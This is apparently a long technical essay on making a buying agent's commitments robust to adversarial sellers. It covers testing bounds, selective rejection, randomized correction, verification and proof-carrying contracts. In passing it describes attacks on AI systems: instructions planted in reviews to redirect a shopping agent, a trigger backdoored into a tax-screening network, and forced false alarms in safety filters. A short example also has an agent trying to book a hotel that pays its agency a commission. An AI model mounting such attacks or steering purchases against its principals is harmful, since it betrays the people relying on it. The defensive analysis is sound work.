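Fearon compares two crises. In 1914, Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to reject its ultimatum and fight. When Serbia mobilised, Austria-Hungary believed that Serbia would resist, but attacked anyway. In the dispute that ended in 1903, Germany gathered from enquiries in Washington that the United States would not object, and used warships to make Venezuela pay its debts. The United States then assembled a large fleet in the Caribbean. Germany agreed to arbitration, although it was doubtful whether President Roosevelt would have gone to war.

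Automated retaliation could lead an evaluator into the same mistake. Imagine two organisations that each face 100 potential intruders, 80 of them opportunists and 20 determined. Both send an automatic warning when they notice someone probing their network. One has a reputation for rarely retaliating, so all 100 probe it. The opportunists leave when warned, and the other 20 attack. The other organisation has a reputation for nearly always retaliating, so only the ten most determined probe it. They expected a warning, so only two leave and the other eight attack.

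Warnings worked 80% of the time for the lenient organisation and 20% of the time for the strict one, yet the strict one suffered fewer than half as many attacks. An evaluator who compared these success rates would recommend the wrong policy. The right comparison is attacks per potential intruder, which were 20% for the lenient organisation and 8% for the strict one, but nobody has a list of the intruders who stayed away. Disclosing the policy makes the problem worse, because an intruder who has already run it learns nothing from a warning and attacks only if the attack seems worthwhile. Nearly every warning on record will then have failed, even if the policy has kept many intruders away.

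The historical evidence for Fearon's argument is decent but mixed. In Huth's data, defenders were more likely to fight for a state if they were allied with it or close to it, and their threats failed more often in those cases, as the argument predicts. The trade results go against the argument, because defenders were also more likely to fight for states they traded with heavily, but their threats on behalf of those states succeeded more often. Fearon describes the comparison of different countries' threats in 1914 as supportive rather than decisive, partly because it depends on guesses about what would have happened if Britain had made a clearer threat earlier.

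Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect documents. At Munich in 1938, the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade Hitler from attacking Czechoslovakia immediately, but the two countries also gave in to his demand for part of its territory. Huth and Russett counted this as a failure of deterrence, while Lebow and Stein at first counted it as a partial success. Fearon blames the theory that both pairs of scholars used, which does not account for a threat that leads to a smaller concession. The buying firm would have similar difficulty classifying a case where a seller tries a trick and fails to get an overpayment, but still talks the agent up from a low price to exactly the limit, because the commitment held but the seller gained something by testing it.

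### A long record without a challenge

The buying agent's five clean years could mean that it has no exploitable flaw, or that no seller has seriously looked for one. Suppose we think the agent is as likely to have the foreign-currency flaw as to have none. As with random tests, 10,000 ordinary purchases hardly change the odds. How much the clean record changes them depends on how likely it is that some seller has searched the disclosed network. Assume for simplicity that any search would find the flaw and the seller would then use it.

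If there is a 10% chance that someone has searched for a flaw, the clean record lowers the probability that one exists only from 50% to 47%. If there is a 90% chance, the probability falls to 9%, or to 35% if a search finds the flaw only half the time. Another five years of ordinary purchases would add very little evidence, while one thorough search by a capable seller could add a lot.

Sellers are more likely to have searched for a flaw in an agent when they have more to gain from finding one. An agent that buys stationery for one office may go untested for years, so its record is weak evidence of how it will perform once a thousand firms use it to buy machinery. A seller who finds a flaw may also wait for larger deals before exploiting it, so it isn't safe to assume that flaws are exploited soon after they are found.

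Balancer, a service for trading digital tokens, shows how such a record can end. It runs on *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that hold users' funds and carry out trades according to fixed rules. Anyone can read the code and try it out privately. The second version of Balancer opened in 2021, several security firms audited it, and it handled ordinary trades for years. In November 2025, an attacker took tokens worth more than $100 million from one family of its trading pools.

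The cause was a rounding error too small to matter in a normal trade. The attacker constructed a sequence of trades in which the error was large relative to the amounts involved, and repeated it until the errors added up to a seriously wrong price. The contracts then paid out as their code required. Services that had copied the code were vulnerable to the same attack. Years of normal trading had provided almost no evidence about the attacker's sequence, because ordinary traders had no reason to send it.

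Balancer was also a much harder case than the stationery buyer. Its contracts publicly held a great deal of money, so capable people had strong reason to search them, yet the flaw went unexploited for years. By the calculation above, an evaluator in 2024 would have been right to think a serious flaw less likely than in a new, unexamined contract. The attack doesn't show that this judgement was unreasonable, or how often old contracts fail. It is a selected case, because a contract is far more likely to make the news if it loses $100 million than if it keeps working. To estimate the failure rate, one would need to follow all contracts of similar age and value, including those that nobody has robbed.

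## Limiting what the counterparty can choose

A seller who can make any offer to the buying agent can pick the one offer that makes it overpay. The firm can limit that freedom by accepting only offers from a fixed list, controlling how sellers produce their offers, or having the agent decline offers unlike those in its training data. These restrictions restore some of the value of statistical testing. But the firm loses some deals with each restriction, and declining an offer can break a commitment to act.

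### A fixed menu

Suppose the firm buys ten products, allows ten asking prices for each, and offers five sets of delivery and payment terms. That makes 500 complete forms. A seller can only pick one of these forms, because ordinary code discards anything else before it reaches the agent. The agent replies with a bid, which may vary between runs, and a bid above the limit breaks the commitment.

If the agent always answered a given form in the same way, 500 tests would settle the matter. Because its answers vary, the firm has to test each form many times. Suppose it plans to strike off any form on which the agent fails and keep the rest, and wants to be 95% confident that every form it keeps has a violation rate below 1%. Dividing the 5% error probability equally gives each form 0.05/500 = 0.0001, and the zero-failure formula gives

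n = ln(0.0001) / ln(0.99) ≈ 917.

The firm therefore needs about 920 clean tests per form, or some 460,000 in all. At a cent each, they cost $4,600.

For a single form, 299 clean tests would be enough. But a form with a violation rate just above 1% passes 299 tests one time in twenty, so a firm that started with 500 such forms would keep about 25 of them. Using the smaller error probability prevents this. If the firm instead committed in advance to scrapping the whole menu after a single failure, it would need only 299 tests per form, or about 150,000 in all, because even one bad form would have a 95% chance of failing a test and so eliminating the menu.

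Even if a seller studies the network after the tests and always picks the form with the highest violation rate, that rate is still below 1%. This improves on the original record, but a 1% rate would still allow an average of 20 excessive bids in 2,000 purchases. Showing that every form's rate is below 0.03% takes about 30,700 tests per form, or 15 million tests in total, and costs roughly $150,000.

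Requiring a perfect record also removes good forms. A form with a violation rate of one in 1,000, a tenth of the maximum the firm allows, passes all 917 tests only 40% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, derive exact tests for showing that a rate is below a threshold, including when some trials fail. If the firm decides beforehand to allow one failure per form, it needs about 1,170 tests of each form for the same confidence, but the good form then passes 67% of the time.

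All of this assumes that the agent receives only the form. If the form has a box for a five-letter order reference, the seller can choose from about 12 million entries, and the 500 forms become six billion situations. Testing each of them by the same method would take about 15 trillion tests. With a comments box, there would be far too many situations to test.

Hidden fields cause the same problem but are harder to notice. The software may pass the agent the seller's name, the time of sending or the text of earlier messages, and a seller can vary all of these. If the agent remembers just one previous deal, it faces 250,000 ordered pairs of forms. The firm has to remove such fields or test them too.

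*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) builds a similar restriction into working agents. One language model reads text from strangers but cannot act on it. It can pass only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a fixed list to a second model, which acts. The design also caps the length of any list, because a long list of numbers could encode a message. In the shopping agent, the reading model reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10. An instruction planted in a review turned the unprotected agent away from the right product in 31.7% of cases and the protected agent in none. The protected agent also shopped about as well as the unprotected one, with a success rate of 22.4% compared with 21.8%.

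However, the protected agent still read the rest of the product page as ordinary text. That was reasonable in an experiment about hostile reviewers, but the buying firm has to worry about the seller, who writes the page.

False information can also fit the permitted format, and Jacob and colleagues say their method does not prevent this kind of deception. If a contract costs 110 but the reading model outputs 90, an agent with a limit of 100 will accept it. The firm can avoid this by signing only its own form, so that it owes the price the agent saw.

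A menu may exclude useful deals. When Jacob and colleagues applied the same restriction to an agent that repairs software, its success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the acting model could no longer read the bug reports. The buying firm would likewise miss a supplier's offer of 15% off for delivery in any week of March if no form allowed for it. Adding a form requires only about 920 more tests, so the firm can extend the menu when it notices it keeps turning away a particular kind of good offer.

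For deterrence, a menu is no use, because an organisation cannot make intruders choose from a list of approved intrusions.

### A known family of distributions

Where a menu is too narrow, the firm may be able to control how offers are generated. For example, a marketplace could require sellers to use one of m approved sales programs. The seller picks the program, which then writes offers at random. Wu and colleagues call each such source an environment, and ask how many tests it takes to estimate a model's failure rate in all m environments at once. Let e now be the largest error allowed in any of these estimates.

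If the environments have nothing in common, the answer is on the order of m/e² tests. Wu and colleagues prove this with a simple construction:

1. Each environment always produces one situation of its own. For each environment, toss a coin to decide whether the agent fails there with probability 1/2 + 2e or 1/2 − 2e.
2. An estimate that is accurate to within e reveals how the coin fell. The average of k random outcomes typically misses the true rate by an amount proportional to 1/√k, so telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/e² tests.
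3. The coins are independent, so tests in one environment provide no information about another. The tester has to pay the full price m times, however cleverly it picks each test.

A hostile seller cares only about the environment with the highest failure rate, but estimating that one rate takes just as much testing in the worst case.

The menu needed fewer tests because failure rates near zero are easier to bound than rates near 50%. A standard method would need about 50,000 tests per form to estimate the failure rate of each of the 500 forms to within one percentage point, whatever the rate was.

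Real sales programs would overlap, since most of them would send many ordinary offers. The firm can then draw all its tests from one common distribution q and use each result for every environment. For a given environment, it weights the result by the density ratio between that environment and q. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but large weights make it erratic, and the chi-squared divergence of the environment from q limits how erratic it can be. The best q is therefore the one that makes the largest of the m divergences as small as possible. Wu and colleagues call that smallest value the *chi-squared radius*, V, and show that the number of tests needed is at most of the order of

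(1 + V) × ln(m/d) / e²,

where d is the permitted probability of error. To keep a few large weights from spoiling the estimates, they divide the tests into blocks, average each block and take the median.

Suppose there are 100 programs. Each sends the same ordinary offers nine times out of ten, and otherwise sends a speciality that no other program uses. The best plan gives about 47% of the tests to ordinary offers and divides the rest equally among the specialities. The factor 1 + V is then 3.6, compared with 100 for programs that have nothing in common. It is so much smaller because each speciality makes up only a tenth of its program's offers, so a rough estimate for it is enough. The estimates also cover a seller who switches between programs, since that seller's violation rate is a weighted average of the programs' rates.

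Even an infinite family of environments can be manageable. Suppose the seller chooses a single probability, and each of the offer's k yes/no features is independently "yes" with that probability. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed to cover every possible choice grows only as √k, apart from a logarithmic factor. For thirty features, √k is about 5.5. If the seller could instead set each of the thirty features separately, there would be about a billion possible environments, with no overlap between them.

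These results assume that the tester knows the whole family. A marketplace that runs the sales programs itself could ensure this, but a survey of past sellers could not. The results also assume that the seller does not interfere with the program's random choices, because a seller who can restart the program until it produces a useful offer regains control of the offer.

### Declining unfamiliar offers

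If the firm cannot restrict the offers or how sellers produce them, it can try to have the agent decline unfamiliar ones. Letting a method decline inputs is a form of *selective* learning. An adversary can keep repeating a single error that such a method has missed, so Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the new inputs, without their answers, before it decides which to decline.

Suppose a learner must judge whether a contract's full price exceeds the limit. It receives n past contracts, drawn at random, with the correct answers. An adversary who knows everything, including the rule the learner has found, then supplies n new contracts without answers. The learner may decline to answer for some contracts. The method controls two rates. The *error rate* is the share of the new contracts that the learner answers wrongly, and declined contracts don't count as errors. The *rejection rate*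 is the share of ordinary contracts, drawn in the same way as the past ones, that it declines. Keeping only one rate at zero is easy, since the learner can decline every contract to avoid errors or decline none to avoid rejections.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, keeps both low. With a tolerance of 2%, it works as follows:

1. Find a rule, h, that gives the correct answer on every past contract.
2. Search for another rule that agrees with h on every past contract but disagrees with it on as many as possible of the new contracts not yet declined.
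3. If the two disagree on more than 2% of the new contracts, decline every contract on which they differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer the contracts that remain.

The true rule also agrees with h on every past contract. If h still gave wrong answers on more than 2% of the batch, step 2 would find the true rule or one that disagreed with h even more, and the algorithm would continue. So when it stops, h is wrong on at most 2% of the batch. Each round removes more than 2% of the batch, so there are fewer than 50 rounds. The algorithm never declines a past contract, and with enough data it will rarely decline a new one drawn the same way. If a seller sends one trick thousands of times, that trick becomes a large share of the batch, and the algorithm removes it.

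The method needs several assumptions. The correct answer for a given contract must not change, contracts must arrive in batches, and the true rule must belong to a known class of limited complexity. The measure of complexity is the *VC dimension*, v, which is the largest number of inputs to which rules in the class can assign every possible pattern of yes and no. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that both rates can then be kept to roughly

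√(2v × log₂(2n) / n).

With v = 10, a million past contracts and a million new ones, this is about 2%, which still allows 20,000 wrong answers in the batch. The guarantee also weakens if no rule in the class fits perfectly. If the best rule is wrong for 1% of contracts, no learner can be guaranteed to keep both rates below about 3.5%.

Searching the class in step 2 can take an impractical amount of computing. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient methods for several simple classes, provided that the training inputs follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation for rules of the form "A and B, or C and D". Real contracts do not follow such standard distributions,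 so neither result is ready for the buying agent to use.

Rejectron decides which inputs to decline after the adversary has chosen them. If the firm instead publishes an agent whose rule for declining contracts is already fixed, the seller moves last and can search for a contract that the agent accepts and gets wrong.

### Learning during use

The learner can move last again if it keeps learning while in use. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes such a setting, where an adversary slips inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The learner answers each input or abstains, and then sees the correct answer. It is penalized for every mistake, but for abstaining only if the input was ordinary.

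Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, work out how well a learner can do here. Their learner keeps track of the rules that fit everything it has seen. If either answer would leave many possibilities open, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more open, so a mistake reduces its measure of the remaining uncertainty by at least a quarter. A learner that knows the ordinary distribution makes at most

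v × ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes in T rounds, whatever the adversary injects, and on average no more than two needless abstentions. With v = 10, that is at most 264 mistakes in 2,000 purchases and 480 in a million. If the learner does not know the distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, both numbers can be kept to the order of √(v × T), and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this balance in general.

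The number of mistakes grows slowly, but a learner that improves by making mistakes is a poor match for a promise never to overpay. The learner also keeps changing, so the firm would have to disclose a learning procedure instead of a fixed network.

### Stopping partway through a negotiation

Rejectron answers separate questions, whereas a negotiation is a sequence of actions in which each reply affects what comes next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the method to such sequences. Their learner imitates an expert, who could be an experienced human buyer. It has records of what the expert saw and did in familiar conditions. For new conditions, it has records only of what the expert saw. The algorithm, SeqRejectron, has three main steps in its simplest version, where policies make no random choices:

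1. Collect every policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, and choose one of them to run.
2. Use the records from the new conditions to choose a small committee from the same collection.
3. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first point where any committee member would act differently.

The danger is that the running policy departs from what the expert would do before any committee member objects. If we draw the expert's policy and K committee members at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the expert's policy is the first to disagree with the running policy, strictly ahead of all the others, is at most 1/(K + 1), or 2% for a committee of 49. By a standard theorem about two-player games, it follows that there is a way to choose the committee at random that works whichever policy in the pool is the expert's.

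The size of the committee does not depend on the length of the negotiation. If the firm applied Rejectron separately to each step, the number of example negotiations needed for the guarantee would grow with the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron avoids this growth if the total cost of a negotiation stays bounded and the class of policies does not become more complex as negotiations get longer.

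The researchers tried a simplified version with three committee members on a simulated moon landing. The learner trained on windless flights and then had to land in wind. With a suitable threshold for disagreement, it almost never handed control to the expert in calm conditions but handed it over much more often in wind. However, the wind did not change in response to the stopping rule. The guarantee requires records of the expert in the new conditions, and a seller who changes tactics after reading the published policy creates conditions that those records do not cover.

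### When declining breaks the commitment

Selective learning limits how often the agent declines ordinary offers, but sets no fixed limit on how often it declines a hostile seller's offers. Goldwasser and colleagues' best general limit is the ordinary rejection rate plus the total variation distance between ordinary offers and the seller's. This limit reaches 100% if the seller sends no ordinary offers.

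A counterparty may therefore be able to force the agent to abstain. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates such attacks, in which an attacker makes a language model's safety filter raise false alarms and block legitimate requests.

For the buying agent this is mostly a nuisance, since the firm loses a deal but keeps to its limit. It matters more if declined offers go to staff who can pay above the limit. A seller who expects a better deal from staff can then send odd offers on purpose. To prevent this, the firm has to apply the limit to whoever takes over.

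If the commitment is a promise to act, abstaining breaks it. If the organisation that promises to retaliate against intrusions has a policy that does nothing in unfamiliar situations, an attacker can reduce the probability of retaliation to zero just by making the intrusion look unfamiliar. A firm that promises to buy from any seller who quotes below a certain price would likewise break its promise by declining a strange offer below that price.

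The default action, which the agent takes whenever it abstains, must therefore satisfy the commitment. If the commitment is a price limit, the agent can refuse the offer by default. If it is a promise to retaliate, the agent must retaliate by default, which is dangerous when it has misread an innocent event. With a rejection rate of 2% and 10,000 ordinary events a day, the organisation would retaliate against innocent people 200 times a day.

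A milder default may be enough. If the organisation responds to every unclear case with a suspension, the attacker loses 150. That still deters an intrusion worth 100 to the attacker, and it does less harm to the innocent. But the organisation has to state in its published commitment that a suspension counts as keeping the promise in such cases.

The default also determines how an attacker can try to evade retaliation. An attacker can try to block the alarm if the organisation retaliates only when one arrives, but has to forge an all-clear if the organisation retaliates unless it receives one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that jamming a signal may be easier than forging an authenticated message, although with physical sensors such as radar, creating a false signal may be easier than suppressing a real one. Retaliation by default is therefore probably harder to evade where messages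 are authenticated, but it also lets a third party provoke retaliation against someone innocent by jamming the all-clear.

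## Guarantees that hold in each situation

Limiting the seller to a menu of permitted offers, or having the agent decline odd ones, keeps the situations close to those the firm tested. Another remedy is to give a guarantee for each situation separately, so that it doesn't matter which one the seller picks. Programmers have needed such guarantees for systems much simpler than negotiating agents, including a common way of storing data.

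### Randomness drawn after the choice

A *hash table* stores items so that a program can find them again quickly. The program applies a formula, the *hash function*, to each item's key, such as a customer's name, to choose one of many buckets for the item. To add or find a key, the program looks through only that key's bucket. If the keys spread evenly, each bucket holds an item or two, and storing n items takes time proportional to n. If they all land in one bucket, the program compares each new key with all the earlier ones, making about n²/2 comparisons in total. With random keys and b buckets, the probability of this is (1/b)^(n−1), which is so small that many programmers ignored it.

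In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) chose keys that would collide in a hash table. One of their targets was the hash table built into Perl. In 30 minutes on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 short strings that each returned the hash function to its starting value of zero. Any three of these strings joined together also hash to zero, which gave them 46³, or about 97,000, keys for the same bucket. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to store about 90,000 of these keys. Perl 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, stored the same keys in under two seconds but took 6,838 seconds to store a set chosen to collide under the new function.

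A test with random keys would have shown both versions to be fast. The same kind of attack worked on Bro, a program that watches a network for intrusions. Crosby and Wallach sent it chosen packets at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem can carry, and Bro dropped 71% of its traffic. An intruder could have got in unnoticed while Bro was dropping traffic.

A more complicated hash function does not solve the problem if the attacker knows which function is used. Even with MD5, a function designed for cryptography, Crosby and Wallach could find about five colliding keys a second by trial and error. They recommended a remedy from *Universal classes of hash functions* (Carter and Wegman, 1979). When the program starts, it picks its hash function at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. In a suitable family, any two different keys share a bucket under at most 1/b of the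 functions, where b is the number of buckets. Summing over the other keys, the expected number that share a given key's bucket is at most (n − 1)/b, where n is the total number of keys. With 90,000 keys and 90,000 buckets, this limit is about one.

Carter and Wegman proved that, for any sequence of keys, the expected time is proportional to n, averaged over the program's choice of function. The protection also takes little computing time. In one of Crosby and Wallach's speed tests, a function of this kind processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for one of the simplest and weakest functions.

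The hash table's guarantee concerns running time, but a guarantee against errors can take the same form. Write f(x) again for the probability that the agent fails in situation x. The sampling bound limits the average of f(x) over situations drawn from D, so it covers most situations. The stronger guarantee is

f(x) ≤ δ for every x,

where δ is a small number and the probability comes only from the system's own random draw. The average of f(x) over any other distribution Q is then also at most δ. "Most inputs" has become "every input, with high probability over the system's own random draw".

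The counterparty must not know the random draw when it chooses its offer. A firm can disclose its policy and still meet this condition by publishing how the agent draws its random numbers and making a fresh draw after the offer arrives. The draw must also replace the input the counterparty chose with inputs it did not choose. Sampling the reply at random is not enough, because a language model usually does this after reading the offer, and f(x) can still be close to 1 for some offers.

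### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

For some calculations this is possible, as Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) showed in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. Suppose a program P is meant to compute a *linear* function f, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs. Let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that adding a uniformly random number to any x gives another uniformly random number. Someone who knows P can pick an x from the 1%, and P will be wrong every time. The following procedure computes f(x) without relying on P's answer for x:

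1. Draw r at random and calculate P(x + r) − P(r).
2. If P is right both times, the result is f(x + r) − f(r), which equals f(x).
3. Both r and x + r are uniformly random, whatever x is. P is therefore wrong on each with a probability of 1%, and wrong on at least one of them with a probability of at most 2%.
4. Repeat this with 15 fresh values of r and take the majority answer. It can be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 tries fail, which happens about 1.5 times in 10 billion.

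The procedure also makes random tests more useful. If P passes 10,000 tests on uniformly drawn inputs, its error rate on such inputs is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. Each try then fails at most 0.06% of the time, and a majority vote of five tries fails at most about twice in a billion, for every x. There is still the usual 5% chance that the tests misled us, but an adversary cannot push the failure rate above this bound by choosing x.

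Wu and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not apply here, because it allows for any policy that a small circuit can compute, and we know the correct function is linear. P may still contain a block of errors that no tester could find, but the procedure makes finding them unnecessary.

A tester can estimate P's error rate without knowing any correct answers. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains the method for a program that computes remainders after division by a fixed number. The tester draws random pairs and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that always outputs zero would pass this check, so the tester also checks that P(z + 1) = P(z) + 1 for random z. Similar methods work for multiplying whole numbers or matrices. To multiply x by y, one splits each at random into two parts and adds the four products of the parts. These problems all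 have *random self-reducibility*, which means that the answer for any input follows easily from the answers for a few random inputs.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to networks that a dishonest supplier may have tampered with. In its example, a tax office buys a network to pick out suspicious returns. The supplier has hidden a trigger in it, so that a slightly rewritten address, such as "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", gets a fraudulent return approved. The paper's methods can remove the effect of such triggers without finding them, but only if the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitable structure. The corrected answers are also accurate only on average, so the answer for a particular return can still be wrong.

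Decisions about offers do not seem to have this structure. Nobody knows how to split a contract with a foreign-currency surcharge into two random contracts so that the right decisions about those two determine the right decision about the original. Adding up the price, fees and surcharges is linear, but ordinary code already does that without error. The hard part is recognising which sentences in the contract create a charge.

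The firm could have the agent read several random rewordings of each offer and follow its majority decision. This might help against a trick that depends on exact wording. But if the trick lies in what the seller proposes, every rewording will contain it.

### Certificates around each input

*Randomised smoothing*, a defence for image classifiers, also relies on random variations of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly what it can guarantee. The defender makes many copies of an image x, adds random noise to each pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer comes up with probability p, which must be more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within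 a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

from x. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and if an adversary moves the image, the cloud moves with it. In the worst case, all the points where the classifier gives a different answer lie together on one side, and the adversary moves the image straight towards them. The edge of that region starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, which is a distance R. A different answer can win a majority only when the centre reaches that edge.

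The defender can estimate p with the zero-failure formula. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.2σ. The samples are independent, as the formula requires, even against an adversary, because the defender draws the noise after the image arrives.

However, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable. If the classifier is wrong about x and everything near it, smoothing certifies the wrong answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues write that smoothing has worked in practice against small changes to an input, but not against a dishonest trainer. They add that such a trainer can corrupt all the answers around a chosen image without noticeably lowering the classifier's overall accuracy. Self-correction avoids this weakness because it draws each random input from the whole range, however the adversary chose x.

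Distance is a reasonable measure for comparing images, because a person usually sees no difference between two that are very close, but it is a poor measure for comparing offers. Changing "30 days" to "3 days", or adding a zero to a fee, alters only one character. Translating the contract into French changes nearly every word but leaves the firm's obligations the same. One can also measure distances between the lists of numbers that language models produce from text, but two contracts that differ only in the currency of a surcharge may be very close by that measure too.

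Even for a price, which is already a number, no useful certificate can exist near the agent's limit. If the limit is 100, the agent may accept an offer at 100.00 but must refuse one at 100.01, so the correct answer changes over a tiny distance. Sellers also have the most reason to set their prices near the limit.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification tools try to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a stated region. With many of them, the user gives a range for each input, and the tool calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take. If the output range lies within the permitted range, the network is safe for every input in the region, including inputs that nobody would have thought to test.

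The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and part of the network computes x − x. A tool that treats the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. If the tool splits this interval in half, the range for each half shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5. The tool can keep splitting until it has proved the property everywhere, found an input that violates it, or run out of time.

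Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verifying neural networks "remains an open problem" after years of work. In the competition, each tool ran on one cloud computer with at most one graphics processor and had up to six hours for each set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with tighter bounds than simple ranges. The test problems included networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which take five numbers as input, and VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Llama-3.3-70B, which frequently bid above its budget in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16. Parameter count is only a rough guide to what the tools can do, because a tool may prove a property of a large network only for a very small region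 of inputs.

A proof may not fully apply to the network in use either. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that whether an input very close to a property's boundary violates the property can depend on the software and hardware that run the network. The organisers fixed both to make their verdicts reproducible. A firm that verified its agent would have to allow a margin for rounding errors or deploy the exact configuration it had verified.

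Even with faster tools, the firm would still have trouble specifying what it wants to prove. "The agent refuses every offer whose full price exceeds the limit" is clear to a person, but a verifier needs a formula that picks out those offers from all possible texts. Such a formula would correctly identify every offer over the limit, so the firm could use it instead of the agent.

### Proof before action

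An offer can contain any text, but money leaves the firm through only a few channels, and each payment has an amount. It is therefore much easier to state a limit on what the agent does than on how it responds to everything it might read. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose a system in which an agent has to supply a mathematical proof with each action, showing that the action respects an agreed limit. For a buying agent with a limit of €100 per unit, it could work as follows:

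1. **Contract.** The firm writes the limit as a formula about a protected register of orders: if an order is for q units, its maximum charge m, including fees, must not exceed 100 × q. The firm also provides a model of each tool that the agent can use. The model of the ordering tool states that a call can add one order to the register and can cost no more than that order's maximum charge.
2. **Proof.** The agent reads an offer and requests an order for 50 units with a maximum charge of €4,900. It attaches a proof that the register will satisfy the formula throughout the operation. In this case the proof is a line of arithmetic, since 4,900 is less than 5,000.
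3. **Checker.** A small program checks every step of the proof. Finding a proof can be difficult, but checking one is easy. The published version uses Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics.
4. **Execution.** A program called the Airlock, which holds the payment credentials, places the order only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

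The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. Leaving aside changes that occur while the checker is at work, the statement is:

Whenever a state s fits what the agent can see and satisfies the contract, every state s′ that the tool's model allows during the action also satisfies the contract.

The agent must also show that the model allows at least one state s′. Otherwise the statement would be trivially true for any action the model does not cover.

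If the register satisfies the contract at the start, and every action preserves it, the register always satisfies the contract. This holds for any sequence of requests, so the seller's messages cannot affect the guarantee. Suppose a seller hides a foreign-currency surcharge that raises the bill to €5,300. If the agent notices and requests a payment of €5,300, it cannot prove that the payment is within the limit. If the agent overlooks the surcharge and sets a maximum charge of €4,900, the payment service pays at most €4,900. As long as the system's assumptions hold, the agent and the Airlock together have an empty defection set, even though the agent's network may have a large one.

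A few lines of ordinary code in the payment system could enforce a limit this simple without proofs. Proofs become useful when safe actions are harder to recognise. Suppose the firm has a total budget for orders in several currencies, and exchange rates may move by up to 2% while an order is pending. A rule simple enough to check automatically, such as a low cap on each order, would block many harmless purchases. Under Ciliberto and colleagues' system, the agent can make any purchase if it can prove that the total will stay within budget in the worst case.

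### What the proofs assume

None of the assumptions behind this guarantee concerns the agent's intentions or abilities. Some concern the Airlock. The checker must accept only valid proofs, and the Airlock must run as designed, start from a state that satisfies the contract, and keep the contract satisfied between the agent's actions. These are claims about software that both parties can inspect. The other assumptions are harder to establish because they concern the world outside:

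- The models must cover everything that the tools can do. If the payment service can add a fee on top of the maximum charge, the register will satisfy the formula while the firm overpays.
- The register must remain accurate. A payment service may charge the firm as soon as it receives an order, so the Airlock has to record the order before sending it. If the Airlock waited for a confirmation that never came, the register would omit a real charge.
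- The contract must express what the firm wants. If the agent signs the seller's form, the firm may legally owe €5,300 even though only €4,900 has left its account. The limit therefore has to cover signatures as well as payments.
- The agent must have no other way to act. An agent that can email an acceptance to the seller may be able to bind the firm without using the ordering tool at all.

A seller can look for a weakness in any of these places, as it could in the network. But the firm now has to defend a few readable payment rules and formulas, which is much easier than defending billions of parameters that people can't read.

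Verified software can still fail, and Ciliberto and colleagues cite research that traced such failures to faulty specifications and to interactions with unverified components. Balancer's contracts did not use this system, but their rounding error is a useful warning, because a proof based on exact arithmetic would have missed it.

The system is also new. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and theorems in Lean, but they leave open how often agents can find the proofs in time. An agent that cannot find a proof does no harm, but it also buys nothing. They also leave open how much it costs to write suitable contracts.

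### Judgement and duties to act

The system suits commitments about amounts, recipients and dates, which a register can record exactly. Commitments that depend on judgement are more difficult. In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Nobody can write a formula for a good hotel, so the two sides appoint an "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from their photos and reviews. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the expert has not yet rated the hotel. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5, which is too low. Asking again does not help, because the first rating stays on record.

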